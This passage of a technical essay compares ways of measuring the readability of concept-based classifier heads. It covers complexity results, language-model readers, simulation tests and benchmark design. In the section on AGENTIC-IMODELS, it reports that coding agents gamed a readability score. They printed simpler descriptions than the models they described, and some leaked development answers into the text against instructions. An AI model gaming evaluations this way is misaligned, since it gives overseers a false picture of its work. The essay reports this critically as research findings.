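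When Virgolin and colleagues tested the model on groups they had left out of the fitting, it explained about 55% of the variation between groups. The total is probably more trustworthy than the individual coefficients, because longer formulas also tend to have more operations, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of operations. The score combines correctness and confidence, so a formula that everyone answers correctly with middling confidence can score the same as one that half the people get wrong with full confidence.

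The researchers then used the score to guide a program that searches for accurate, readable formulas. Across 13 datasets, its formulas were as accurate as those from a search for short formulas, or significantly more accurate. The researchers call these formulas "arguably" more readable, which is weaker evidence than a second survey would provide.

These coefficients don't carry over to concept heads. The survey contained no rules or trees, and its formulas were small. For a single class with 45 weighted concepts, the model gives a negative score, which has no meaning. But if people answered the same questions about linear heads, rule sets and trees built on the same concepts, a model fitted to their answers could estimate how many conditions are as hard to read as one weight.

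### How hard a question is for a computer

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) measures interpretability without human subjects. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another for a given question if a computer needs less computation to answer that question for the first class. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no method this fast exists, assuming certain widely held conjectures in computer science are true. Each concept is either present or absent.

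| Question | Tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of changes that would alter the label? | easy | easy | hard |
| Do these findings settle the label, whatever the other concepts are? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set of findings that settles the label? | hard | easy | harder still |
| If only some concepts are known, how many of the possible cases get this label? | easy | hard | hard |

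The linear waterbird head shows why two of these questions are easy for linear models. A bird with webbed feet and a long bill but no white belly has a total of 3, and the threshold is 2.5. Webbed feet contribute the most, and removing them lowers the total to 1, so one change is enough to flip the label. To find the smallest set of findings that guarantees the label, a program keeps the largest contributions until no change to the other concepts could flip the label. Webbed feet alone guarantee a total of only 2, but webbed feet and a long bill guarantee 3, so the smallest set has two findings.

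In a tree, a program finds the fewest changes by comparing the input with the path to every leaf with a different label. It answers the last question by adding up the cases at each leaf. For example, three of the four possible birds with webbed feet are waterbirds. Barceló and colleagues prove that the smallest set of findings is hard to compute even for trees, and the procedure by Izza and colleagues can miss it.

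For linear models, the last question amounts to counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. The count is quick to compute if the weights are small whole numbers, and fast methods can approximate it closely for other weights.

Trees and linear models thus do better than neural networks on most of these questions, but neither is better than the other overall. The theory is of little use for comparing small neural heads. Barceló and colleagues show that deeper networks can be harder than shallower ones, but the smallest networks for which they prove a difference have 6 and 36 layers.

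*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to rule sets and ordered rule lists. Removing every unnecessary finding from an explanation is quick for trees but hard in general for rule sets. Finding a set of changes that alters the label is also hard in general for rule sets.

It is easier to compute how to turn another bird into a waterbird than the reverse. To turn another bird into a waterbird, a program only has to find the rule with the fewest unmet conditions. To turn a waterbird into something else, it must break every rule at once, and breaking one rule can satisfy another if some rules require a concept that others forbid. The difficulty comes from the number of rules, and all these questions become manageable when there are few rules. The comparison also favors trees, because it measures computation relative to the size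 of the model, and a tree can be far larger than a rule set for the same function.

How models rank on readability can depend on whether we ask about the whole model or one decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares finding the smallest set of inputs that settles one prediction with finding the smallest set that settles every prediction. The second task is harder for linear models, while the first is harder for trees and neural networks. Linear models make the second task hard because a small weight may never change the label, and checking whether it does takes a lot of work when there are many uneven weights. For example, suppose the waterbird head also adds 0.1 for a brown tail. The other concepts always add up to a whole number and the threshold is 2.5, so the 0.1 can never change the label, but NEC still counts this weight.

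Barceló and colleagues analyse the worst case as models grow. This doesn't measure the effort a person needs to read one particular head, and they don't claim that it does. For a head with three concepts, the "hard" questions require checking only eight birds, while a linear head with 22,400 weights counts as easy although nobody could work through it by hand. Simulation is easy for all of these models, including neural networks, because a computer only has to run them. The theory therefore can't be used to rank heads by how easy they are to simulate, which is the task researchers most often use to define readability.

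It is more useful for deciding what software can do for a reader. Someone who must approve a decision tree can use a program to check exactly whether webbed feet and a long bill always lead to "waterbird". With a large neural network, the same check may take too long.

### Language models as readers

A language model can attempt the reader's task. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan et al., 2026) gives GPT-4o the printed text of a fitted model and tests it with questions about that model. For a linear model, the text contains an equation such as y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, and a question might be what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The score is the share of questions that GPT-4o answers correctly. The goal is to design models for AI agents that analyse data, so GPT-4o represents the intended reader and is not only a substitute for a person.

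The 200 questions cover which inputs matter, what the model predicts, how a change affects the prediction, which input would produce a given output, and the model's overall structure. The researchers used 43 during development and kept 157 for testing. On those 157, ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 and a tree with eight leaves scored 0.66. TabPFN, a large pretrained neural network for tables of data, scored 0.17.

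All of these models predict a number from a table, so the scores don't apply directly to heads that choose among 200 species. The scores also depend partly on how well a model fits its data, because the correct answers to some questions come from the known function that generated the data. A model that fits badly can therefore lose points even if its text describes it perfectly.

A larger problem is that the score depends on the printed text, which a designer can change without changing the model. Singh and colleagues had coding agents invent new models by repeatedly editing code to improve both accuracy and the score. In eight of the ten models they selected for closer study, the agent optimised the text's format separately from the predictions. One of them, HingeEBM, can print a single slope for an input even though it calculates with a bent line. A version of it scored 0.71 and predicted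 almost as well as TabPFN, but some of this apparent improvement on the usual trade-off between accuracy and readability may come from printing a simpler model than the one that makes the predictions. If so, the reader also needs to know the text's fidelity to the model.

Some agents even put the answers to the 43 development questions in the printed text, although they were instructed not to. Their models scored much lower on the 157 new questions. After the researchers removed the models with the largest gaps between the two scores, the scores of the remaining 228 models had a correlation of 0.65. Removing those models makes the agreement look better.

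The score also depends on which language model does the reading. When GPT-5.4 answered the development questions for 41 of the models, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.83 with those from GPT-4o, but some models' scores changed a lot. The score for one model made of many boosted trees fell from 0.53 to 0.15, and TabPFN's fell from 0.17 to about zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o sometimes guessed and was sometimes right. TabPFN's score of 0.17 with GPT-4o may therefore come largely from lucky guesses.

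Across all the models, GPT-4o correctly predicted outputs 90% of the time in questions with seven to nine active inputs and 29% of the time in questions with two to four, so difficulty did not simply increase with the number of inputs. There were only three questions of each type, and their wording or the precision they required may have mattered more.

The score seems to capture something useful for AI agents. Four agents that could use the new models improved by 8% to 73% on a benchmark of data-analysis problems. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well the score measures readability for people.

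### Simulating a classifier from its concepts

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to test concept explanations of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. Once the classifier is trained, a program extracts concepts from its internal state and describes each one, for example by the words that activate it most. The test would also work for a concept bottleneck, though these concepts are not part of one.

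The test has three phases:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and, usually, a list of the important concepts for each class.
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each text.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for new texts, without explanations, because these could give away the answer.

The score is the share of correct predictions in the third phase. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, the researchers tested 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers, explanation methods and other settings for about $7, far more than a study with people could cover.

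Non-negative matrix factorization, which represents each internal state as a sum of concepts without subtracting any, ranked first. It beat giving no explanation in 65% of comparisons. Two common methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation.

Poché and colleagues also compared this ranking with measures that are easier to compute. Methods tended to rank lower if a larger share of their concepts was active (a correlation of −0.62) and higher if their concepts preserved more of the classifier's behaviour (0.28 to 0.46, depending on the measure). The total number of concepts had almost no correlation with rank (−0.08). This is weak evidence that long concept lists are harmless, because the prompts left out every concept below a threshold of importance, so the reader could see only a few concepts from a method that has 500.

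The explanations helped only when the researchers hid the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, they made no difference, probably because GPT-4o-mini classified the biographies directly, without using the concepts. A test with bird species would have the same problem, since language models have already learned from their training data that cardinals are red.

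Poché and colleagues did not check their ranking against people's, and they acknowledge that there is no proof that people would produce the same one. Two other language models gave similar rankings, but they could share the same blind spots. Poché and colleagues cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that language models can stand in for people. There, seven language models took the place of participants in an earlier study of explanations about alcohol limits and chemical safety. They reproduced most of its conclusions, but the results varied with the language model and with whether it could see its earlier answers. The earlier study compared two ways of wording an explanation, so this agreement doesn't show whether language models and people find the same concept heads hard to read.

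The results may also change as language models improve. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had two language models predict another model's answers to yes-or-no questions, with and without that model's own explanations. The explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15, because the stronger model already predicted well without them. People also predicted better with explanations, but the difference between the two models shows that the measured benefit depends partly on the reader.

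### High scores without reading the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that some automated tests can be passed without using the explanation. These tests score written explanations of features inside language models. A language model acts as the scorer. It gets an explanation and a passage with some tokens (words or parts of words) marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The correct answer is yes if the passage activates the feature.

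In one large public collection, a program cut the activating passages to 17 tokens, nearly always with the strongest activation in the middle. The rule "yes if the middle token is marked" ignores the description, but it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. Chen reconstructed the marks because the collection didn't store them, and the rule's score drops to 0.880 under a different assumption about where they were. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, reached 0.969.

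This doesn't prove that the language models used the shortcut. In the few examples where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it, and a separate test on another scorer did not show that the position cue changed which features ranked highest. But a score of 0.838 is poor evidence of a good description when a rule that never reads the description does better. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best such rule next to every scorer's score. Chen also tests scorers with descriptions of other features. On passages without the position cue, one scorer's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right descriptions and at 0.013 when it had the wrong ones, so it must have been using the descriptions.

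The same controls would suit a test in which a language model reads concept heads. The researcher could ask every question once with the correct head, once with no head, and once with a head for different species. If the language model names the cardinal equally often each time, its score reflects what it already knows about birds.

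## How the choice of measure decides which head wins

There is no accepted way to convert between weights, conditions and tests, and neither operation counts nor language-model readers provide one. Anyone comparing different kinds of head therefore has to choose what to count. That choice can determine the result before anyone trains a model, as two small functions show.

### Three of five, and two pairs

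The first function is a checklist that outputs "yes" if at least three of five concepts are present, which is how doctors usually define metabolic syndrome. A linear head gives each concept a weight of 1 and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds 2.5, so it needs five nonzero weights.

A rule set can't express "at least three of these five concepts" as a count, so it has to list every group of three. There are ten such groups, which gives ten rules with three conditions each, or 30 conditions in total. All ten rules are needed because a case with exactly three concepts present satisfies only the rule for those three.

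A tree tests concepts one at a time and stops when it has found three present or three absent. Two of its leaves come after three tests, six after four and twelve after five, so it has depth 5 and 20 leaves. If all 32 combinations are equally common, the tree stops after three tests in a quarter of cases, after four in three eighths and after five in three eighths, for an average of 3 × 1/4 + 4 × 3/8 + 5 × 3/8 = 4.125 tests. The order of the tests doesn't matter because the five concepts are interchangeable.

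The second function is the waterbird definition that made trees repeat tests in different branches: webbed feet and a long bill, or long legs and a white belly. It has the form "(A and B) or (C and D)". A rule set needs two rules with two conditions each. The tree has depth 4, seven leaves and an average path of 2.625 tests.

No linear head computes this function at all. Suppose one did, with weights a, b, c and d, and answered "yes" when the total exceeded a threshold t. Four inputs are enough to rule it out:

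| Concepts present | Correct answer | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | yes | a + b > t |
| C and D only | yes | c + d > t |
| A and C only | no | a + c ≤ t |
| B and D only | no | b + d ≤ t |

Adding the first two lines gives a + b + c + d > 2t. Adding the last two gives a + b + c + d ≤ 2t. These contradict each other, so no such weights exist. The same holds for a head with a separate total for each class, because the difference between two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

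A linear head can come close, though. With weights 1, 1, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 3.5, it classifies 15 of the 16 possible inputs correctly. It misses only the bird with just A and B, webbed feet and a long bill, whose total is 2, so it fails to implement one of the two rules that define the label.

The head's accuracy mostly reflects how common the misclassified birds are. If all 16 inputs are equally common, its accuracy is 93.75%, which seems a small loss in exchange for a familiar kind of head. If the missed bird makes up 1% of the data, accuracy is 99% and the missing rule is hard to notice. If the data consisted of the four birds in the table in equal numbers, no linear head could do better than 75%.

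Here are the two functions under all the usual counts. The entries for NCC assume that all combinations of concepts are equally common:

| Measure | At least three of five | (A and B) or (C and D) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 5 | impossible (4 for the head that gets 15 of 16 right) |
| NCC at 95%, concepts coded −1 and 1 | 5 | impossible (4 for the same head) |
| NCC at 95%, concepts coded 0 and 1 | 2.5 | impossible (2 for the same head) |
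| Rules | 10 | 2 |
| Conditions per rule | 3 | 2 |
| Conditions in total | 30 | 4 |
| Depth of the tree | 5 | 4 |
| Leaves | 20 | 7 |
| Tests in the tree as drawn | 19 | 6 |
| Average tests per input | 4.125 | 2.625 |
| Conditions when each "yes" path becomes a rule | 45 | 9 |

When someone reads the whole head, the linear form is the smallest on the checklist, with 5 weights compared with 19 tests and 30 conditions for the other heads. On the two pairs, the rule set is the smallest, and the linear form is no longer in the comparison.

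The ranking can also reverse for the same function. Verifying a "yes" on the checklist takes only one rule with three conditions, fewer than the five weights or the tree's average of 4.125 tests. A paper could truthfully report 3 against 5 to favour rules, or 5 against 30 to favour linear heads.

The common comparison of rules with leaves can never favour the tree. Each path to "yes" is already a rule, so the smallest rule set never has more rules than the tree has leaves. Comparing tests with conditions favours the tree (19 tests against 30 conditions), because the rules repeat tests that appear only once in the tree.

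### More concepts, larger gaps

The gap on the checklist grows very quickly with the number of concepts. If n is odd and the answer is "yes" when more than half of the n concepts are present, a "yes" requires at least m = (n + 1)/2 concepts. The linear head needs n weights, the rule set needs C(n, m) rules of m conditions each, and the tree has 2 · C(n, m) leaves, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m concepts out of n.

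| Concepts | Weights | Rules | Conditions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 11 | 11 | 462 | 2,772 | 924 |
| 21 | 21 | 352,716 | 3,879,876 | 705,432 |

The tree in the last row has a depth of only 21, so a paper that reported depth would show the tree and the linear head as equally readable.

With more pairs, the rules win instead. Ten pairs need ten rules with 20 conditions in total, while the tree needs 2,047 leaves. A linear head still can't compute the function.

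This rules out a fixed conversion such as "one weight is worth six conditions". For the checklist, the right ratio is six with five concepts, 252 with eleven and 184,756 with 21. Any conversion would have to be based on how hard people find the heads, and it might well differ between functions.

### Entropy-based networks against trees and rule lists

This exercise changes how we can read published comparisons. Barbiero and colleagues plot the complexity of each method's formulas against their error, and conclude that the entropy-based network's formulas are always "non-dominated", meaning that no rival is both shorter and more accurate. The table shows the average number of conditions per class, with the formulas' F1 score as a percentage in brackets. F1 is high only if a formula finds most examples of its class and most of the examples it picks belong to that class.

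| | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the count covers | a formula that approximates the network | every path to the class, with shared tests repeated | each rule, plus the failure of all earlier rules |
| How the researchers set its size | search over settings | cap on height: 5, or 30 for birds | default settings |
| Intensive care | 3.5 (66.9%) | 66.6 (69.2%) | 57.7 (70.6%) |
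| Political regimes | 3.1 (89.9%) | 30.2 (85.5%) | 145.7 (91.2%) |
| Even or odd digits | 50.0 (99.6%) | 47.5 (99.7%) | 1,352.3 (99.8%) |
| Bird species | 3.7 (95.2%) | 45.9 (89.4%) | 8.9 (96.0%) |

On the digits, the paper's own numbers contradict the "always" in its conclusion. The tree's formulas are very slightly shorter and more accurate than the network's.

The larger problem is that the count distorts the scores of the other two methods. A tree of height 5 contains at most 31 tests, and a reader makes at most five of them for one patient. Yet the intensive-care tree scores 66.6 per class, because the tests on each path are counted separately.

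Some of those paths could also be merged. In the tree's printed formula for recovery, the first two paths share four tests and differ only in the result of the fifth. Since both lead to "recover", the fifth test is unnecessary, and their ten conditions shrink to four. The count penalizes the rule lists more, because it expands lists that a person would read in order.

The methods also didn't get equal chances to produce short rules. For the entropy-based networks, the researchers searched for settings that gave accurate models and accurate formulas, and the extraction step left out rules that didn't help. The trees had a height limit meant to keep their rules about as long as those of the other methods, and the paper describes no other pruning. The rule lists kept their software's default settings because tuning them would have taken too long (a single run on the bird data took about three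 days). A tree of height 3 has at most eight leaves, which would give at most 12 conditions per class on the two-class tasks. Such a tree might have been nearly as accurate, but the paper doesn't report this.

The accuracy figure also describes the network, while the length describes its formulas. On the intensive care data, the entropy-based network labels 79.1% of patients correctly, compared with 77.5% for the tree. But people read the network's formulas, and those have a lower F1 score than the tree's.

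I would not throw out the whole comparison for this.

On political regimes, the network's two formulas have about six conditions in total and are four points more accurate than the tree's, a lead that would probably hold under any reasonable way of counting conditions. On the birds, the network's formulas are also shorter and more accurate than the tree's, though the rule lists, with about nine conditions per species, are slightly more accurate still. However, the tenfold and twentyfold differences in length come largely from how the count treats each form.

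### LM4CV under two budgets

The choice of what to count can also reverse a ranking among linear heads. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced LM4CV in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. They wanted a list of concepts short enough for a person to check, so they count the concepts in the whole model. Their method first uses a language model to generate a large pool of concepts. It then learns a small set of vectors that separate the classes well, and replaces each vector with the closest concept from the pool. A dense linear head then predicts the class from the selected concepts.

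LM4CV classifies 200 bird species with 60.27% accuracy using only 32 concepts. LaBo, a competing method, needs at least one concept per class, so it can't use fewer than 200 concepts on this task.

Srivastava and colleagues compared the same two models by NEC:

| Task and limit | LM4CV | LaBo | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 concepts in total | 63.88% | 60.93% | n/a |
| Birds, 400 concepts in total | 64.05% | 62.61% | n/a |
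| Birds, NEC=5 | 3.63% | 41.97% | 25.37% |
| ImageNet, NEC=5 | 3.77% | 24.27% | 18.04% |
| ImageNet, average of six NEC levels | 26.65% | 45.53% | 39.63% |

The winner under one limit does worse than random concepts under the other. A dense head can reach five weights per class only by keeping five concepts in the entire model. Five yes-or-no concepts have 32 combinations, so a head that used them could name at most 32 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and would be right at most 3.2% of the time. LM4CV's scores are soft, so this bound doesn't strictly apply, but its 3.77% accuracy is close to it. With the random layer, the sparse head could pick a different five of 4,096 concepts for each class.

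Srivastava and colleagues give roughly this explanation, but it can't fully explain the bird results. Yan and colleagues report 31.67% with eight concepts, and removing three more is unlikely to lower this to 3.63%. The two papers used different versions of CLIP, and differences in training may matter too.

Each paper also cut the rival method down to fit its own limit. LaBo normally uses 50 concepts per class, or 10,000 for the birds, and Yan and colleagues cut that to 200 and 400. In the NEC comparison, LaBo kept its concepts but got a new sparse head, because it had no method for controlling NEC. LM4CV didn't get a sparse head. A version of it with a few hundred concepts and five weights per class would have been an obvious thing to try and might have done much better.

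One count measures the size of the vocabulary and the other measures the length of one explanation, and readers care about both. Either limit also makes random concepts less accurate, so either can help control leakage. Still, the model proposed in each paper wins by that paper's count. The same is true of NCC and the model by De Santis and colleagues. This need not be dishonest, because people who care about a property tend both to measure it and to design for it.

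### Hiding the work in a concept

Adding a fifth concept, E, that means "A and B" easily fixes the linear head on the two pairs. With weights of 2 for E, 1 for C and 1 for D, and a threshold of 1.5, the head gives the right answer for all 16 inputs. It has three nonzero weights, while the inexact head has four and the rule set has four conditions.

The computation has moved from the head into the network that predicts E. This may help the reader if E has a familiar name. Otherwise, the reader has to learn E's definition, which took people extra time in the alien experiments. In the extreme case, a concept that means "waterbird" reduces the head to one weight and explains nothing. The "bird pizza" concepts came close to this.

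Ordinary concept lists contain milder cases. "Black and white striped head" is one concept with one weight, but a rule set built on separate concepts for colour, pattern and body part would need several conditions to express it. Comparing heads is therefore fair only if they share a concept list, or if the count includes the definitions of anything one design adds.

### Denominators and single budgets

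A paper can divide by the number of classes for one head and not for another. With 200 species, a linear head at NEC=5 has 5 weights per class, or 1,000 in total, while a tree of depth 8 has 256 leaves. The linear head looks far smaller than the tree if the paper reports its weights per class, but larger if it reports the total. The extracted bird formulas benefit from the same effect.

Choosing a single budget can matter just as much. On ImageNet, De Santis and colleagues found that Label-Free CBM beat a CLIP-based version of the *Discover-then-Name* model at NCC=5, by 62.20% to 60.23%. Averaged over six NCC levels from 5 to 30, the *Discover-then-Name* version led by 69.98% to 69.08%. On the birds, a variant of VLG-CBM led Label-Free CBM by 11 points at NCC=5 but by only about one point on average.

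Averaging over levels is better than using a single level, but it still hides where the curves cross. The average also depends on which levels the researchers include. Five of these six levels are above 5, so the average mostly describes heads larger than the papers recommend for people.

### What simple counts are good for

Counting is still worthwhile. It takes little effort, while an experiment with people can need hundreds of participants. Two research teams that count the nonzero weights in the same file will get the same number, but they may get different results if they use different participants or language models. Training can also minimise a count directly, while running a user study at every training step is impractical.

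For heads of the same kind, the experiments also mostly support the counts. More lines, more visible weights and longer paths all made models slower or harder to simulate. If two equally accurate linear heads use the same concepts and differ only in the number of weights per class, five in one and thirty in the other, it would be unreasonable to require a user study before preferring the one with five.

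The trouble starts when a count crosses from one kind of head to another, or from one concept list to another.

### A fairer comparison

A comparison across kinds of head could avoid most of these problems with seven steps:

1. Give every head the same concept scores. If a design defines new concepts, add their definitions to its size.
2. Decide which question the reader has to answer. For simulating one decision, count what the reader must look at for a typical input and for the worst one. For approving a model, count the whole head and its vocabulary.
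3. Train each kind of head at many sizes, with the same data and the same effort spent on tuning. Plot accuracy against size separately for each kind, in its own unit.
4. Simplify every form before counting. Merge rules and paths where possible, and leave ordered lists in order if people will read them that way.
5. Score what people read. For an extracted formula, plot the formula's accuracy and report its fidelity next to it.
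6. Pick heads with similar accuracy and list the inputs on which they disagree. A missing rule shows up here even if it costs only 1% of accuracy.
7. Give those heads to people, with the same inputs and the same questions, and measure time and errors.

Only the last step compares the kinds of head, and the first six make sure that it compares the right ones. The comparison doesn't need a huge study, because each person can work through every kind of head, as in the experiment by Slack and colleagues. The winner will probably depend on the question. The checklist already suggests this, since one short rule is enough to verify a "yes", while adding up five weights answers every question about it.

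### Benchmarks with known rules

With real data, nobody knows the smallest exact head of each kind, so a large tree may reflect a hard task or a poor learning algorithm. The synthetic benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* remove this doubt. One shows pictures of fictional robots, called Glorps and Drents, and the researcher sets the rule that maps body parts to robot type. The same data can also come as a table of true concept values, so that errors in recognising concepts don't affect the comparison.

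The rule in the main experiments is a weighted sum. Five features, such as a round head and a closed mouth, add 6 points each and pointy feet add 8, while knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. A robot is probably a Glorp if the total exceeds 16.5. A linear head needs eight weights to always predict the more likely type, while the smallest rule set that does the same has 45 rules with 190 conditions.

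A second rule makes every robot a Glorp unless it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees. This takes three weights, three rules of one condition each, or a tree with four leaves, so the three forms are about the same size here. In the other benchmark, a Sudoku board is valid if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct, which takes 27 weights or a single rule with 27 conditions.

The choice of rule thus favours one form, so linear heads would win on a benchmark that used only the weighted sum. A fair benchmark would include functions like the two pairs, which the robot generator allows.

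The robot example can also test the effect of compound concepts. Foot shape comes in ten subtypes, five of them pointy. If the concept list has the subtypes instead of "pointy feet", while the robots and their labels stay the same, the linear head for the weighted sum grows from 8 weights to 12. A rule set that gives each pointy subtype its own rules grows from 45 rules to 165.

The published experiments were designed to measure how much models gain when someone corrects their concepts, and the standard model's learned head was always a logistic regression. But one Sudoku test compared two heads of the same size. The researchers gave one model the true validity rule and let another learn its head from labels, up to 30% of which they had flipped. The fixed rule lost no accuracy, while the learned head lost about five points. Comparing their sizes would not show this difference, because the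 rule has 27 conditions and the learned head has 27 weights.

Robots would also suit experiments with people. Anyone can see whether a robot has antennae if the picture is larger than the 32-pixel images the models used, and nobody has prior beliefs about what makes a robot a Glorp. But with only two types of robot, a reader has just one total to work out, so the benchmark would need many more types to show how people handle 200 competing species.
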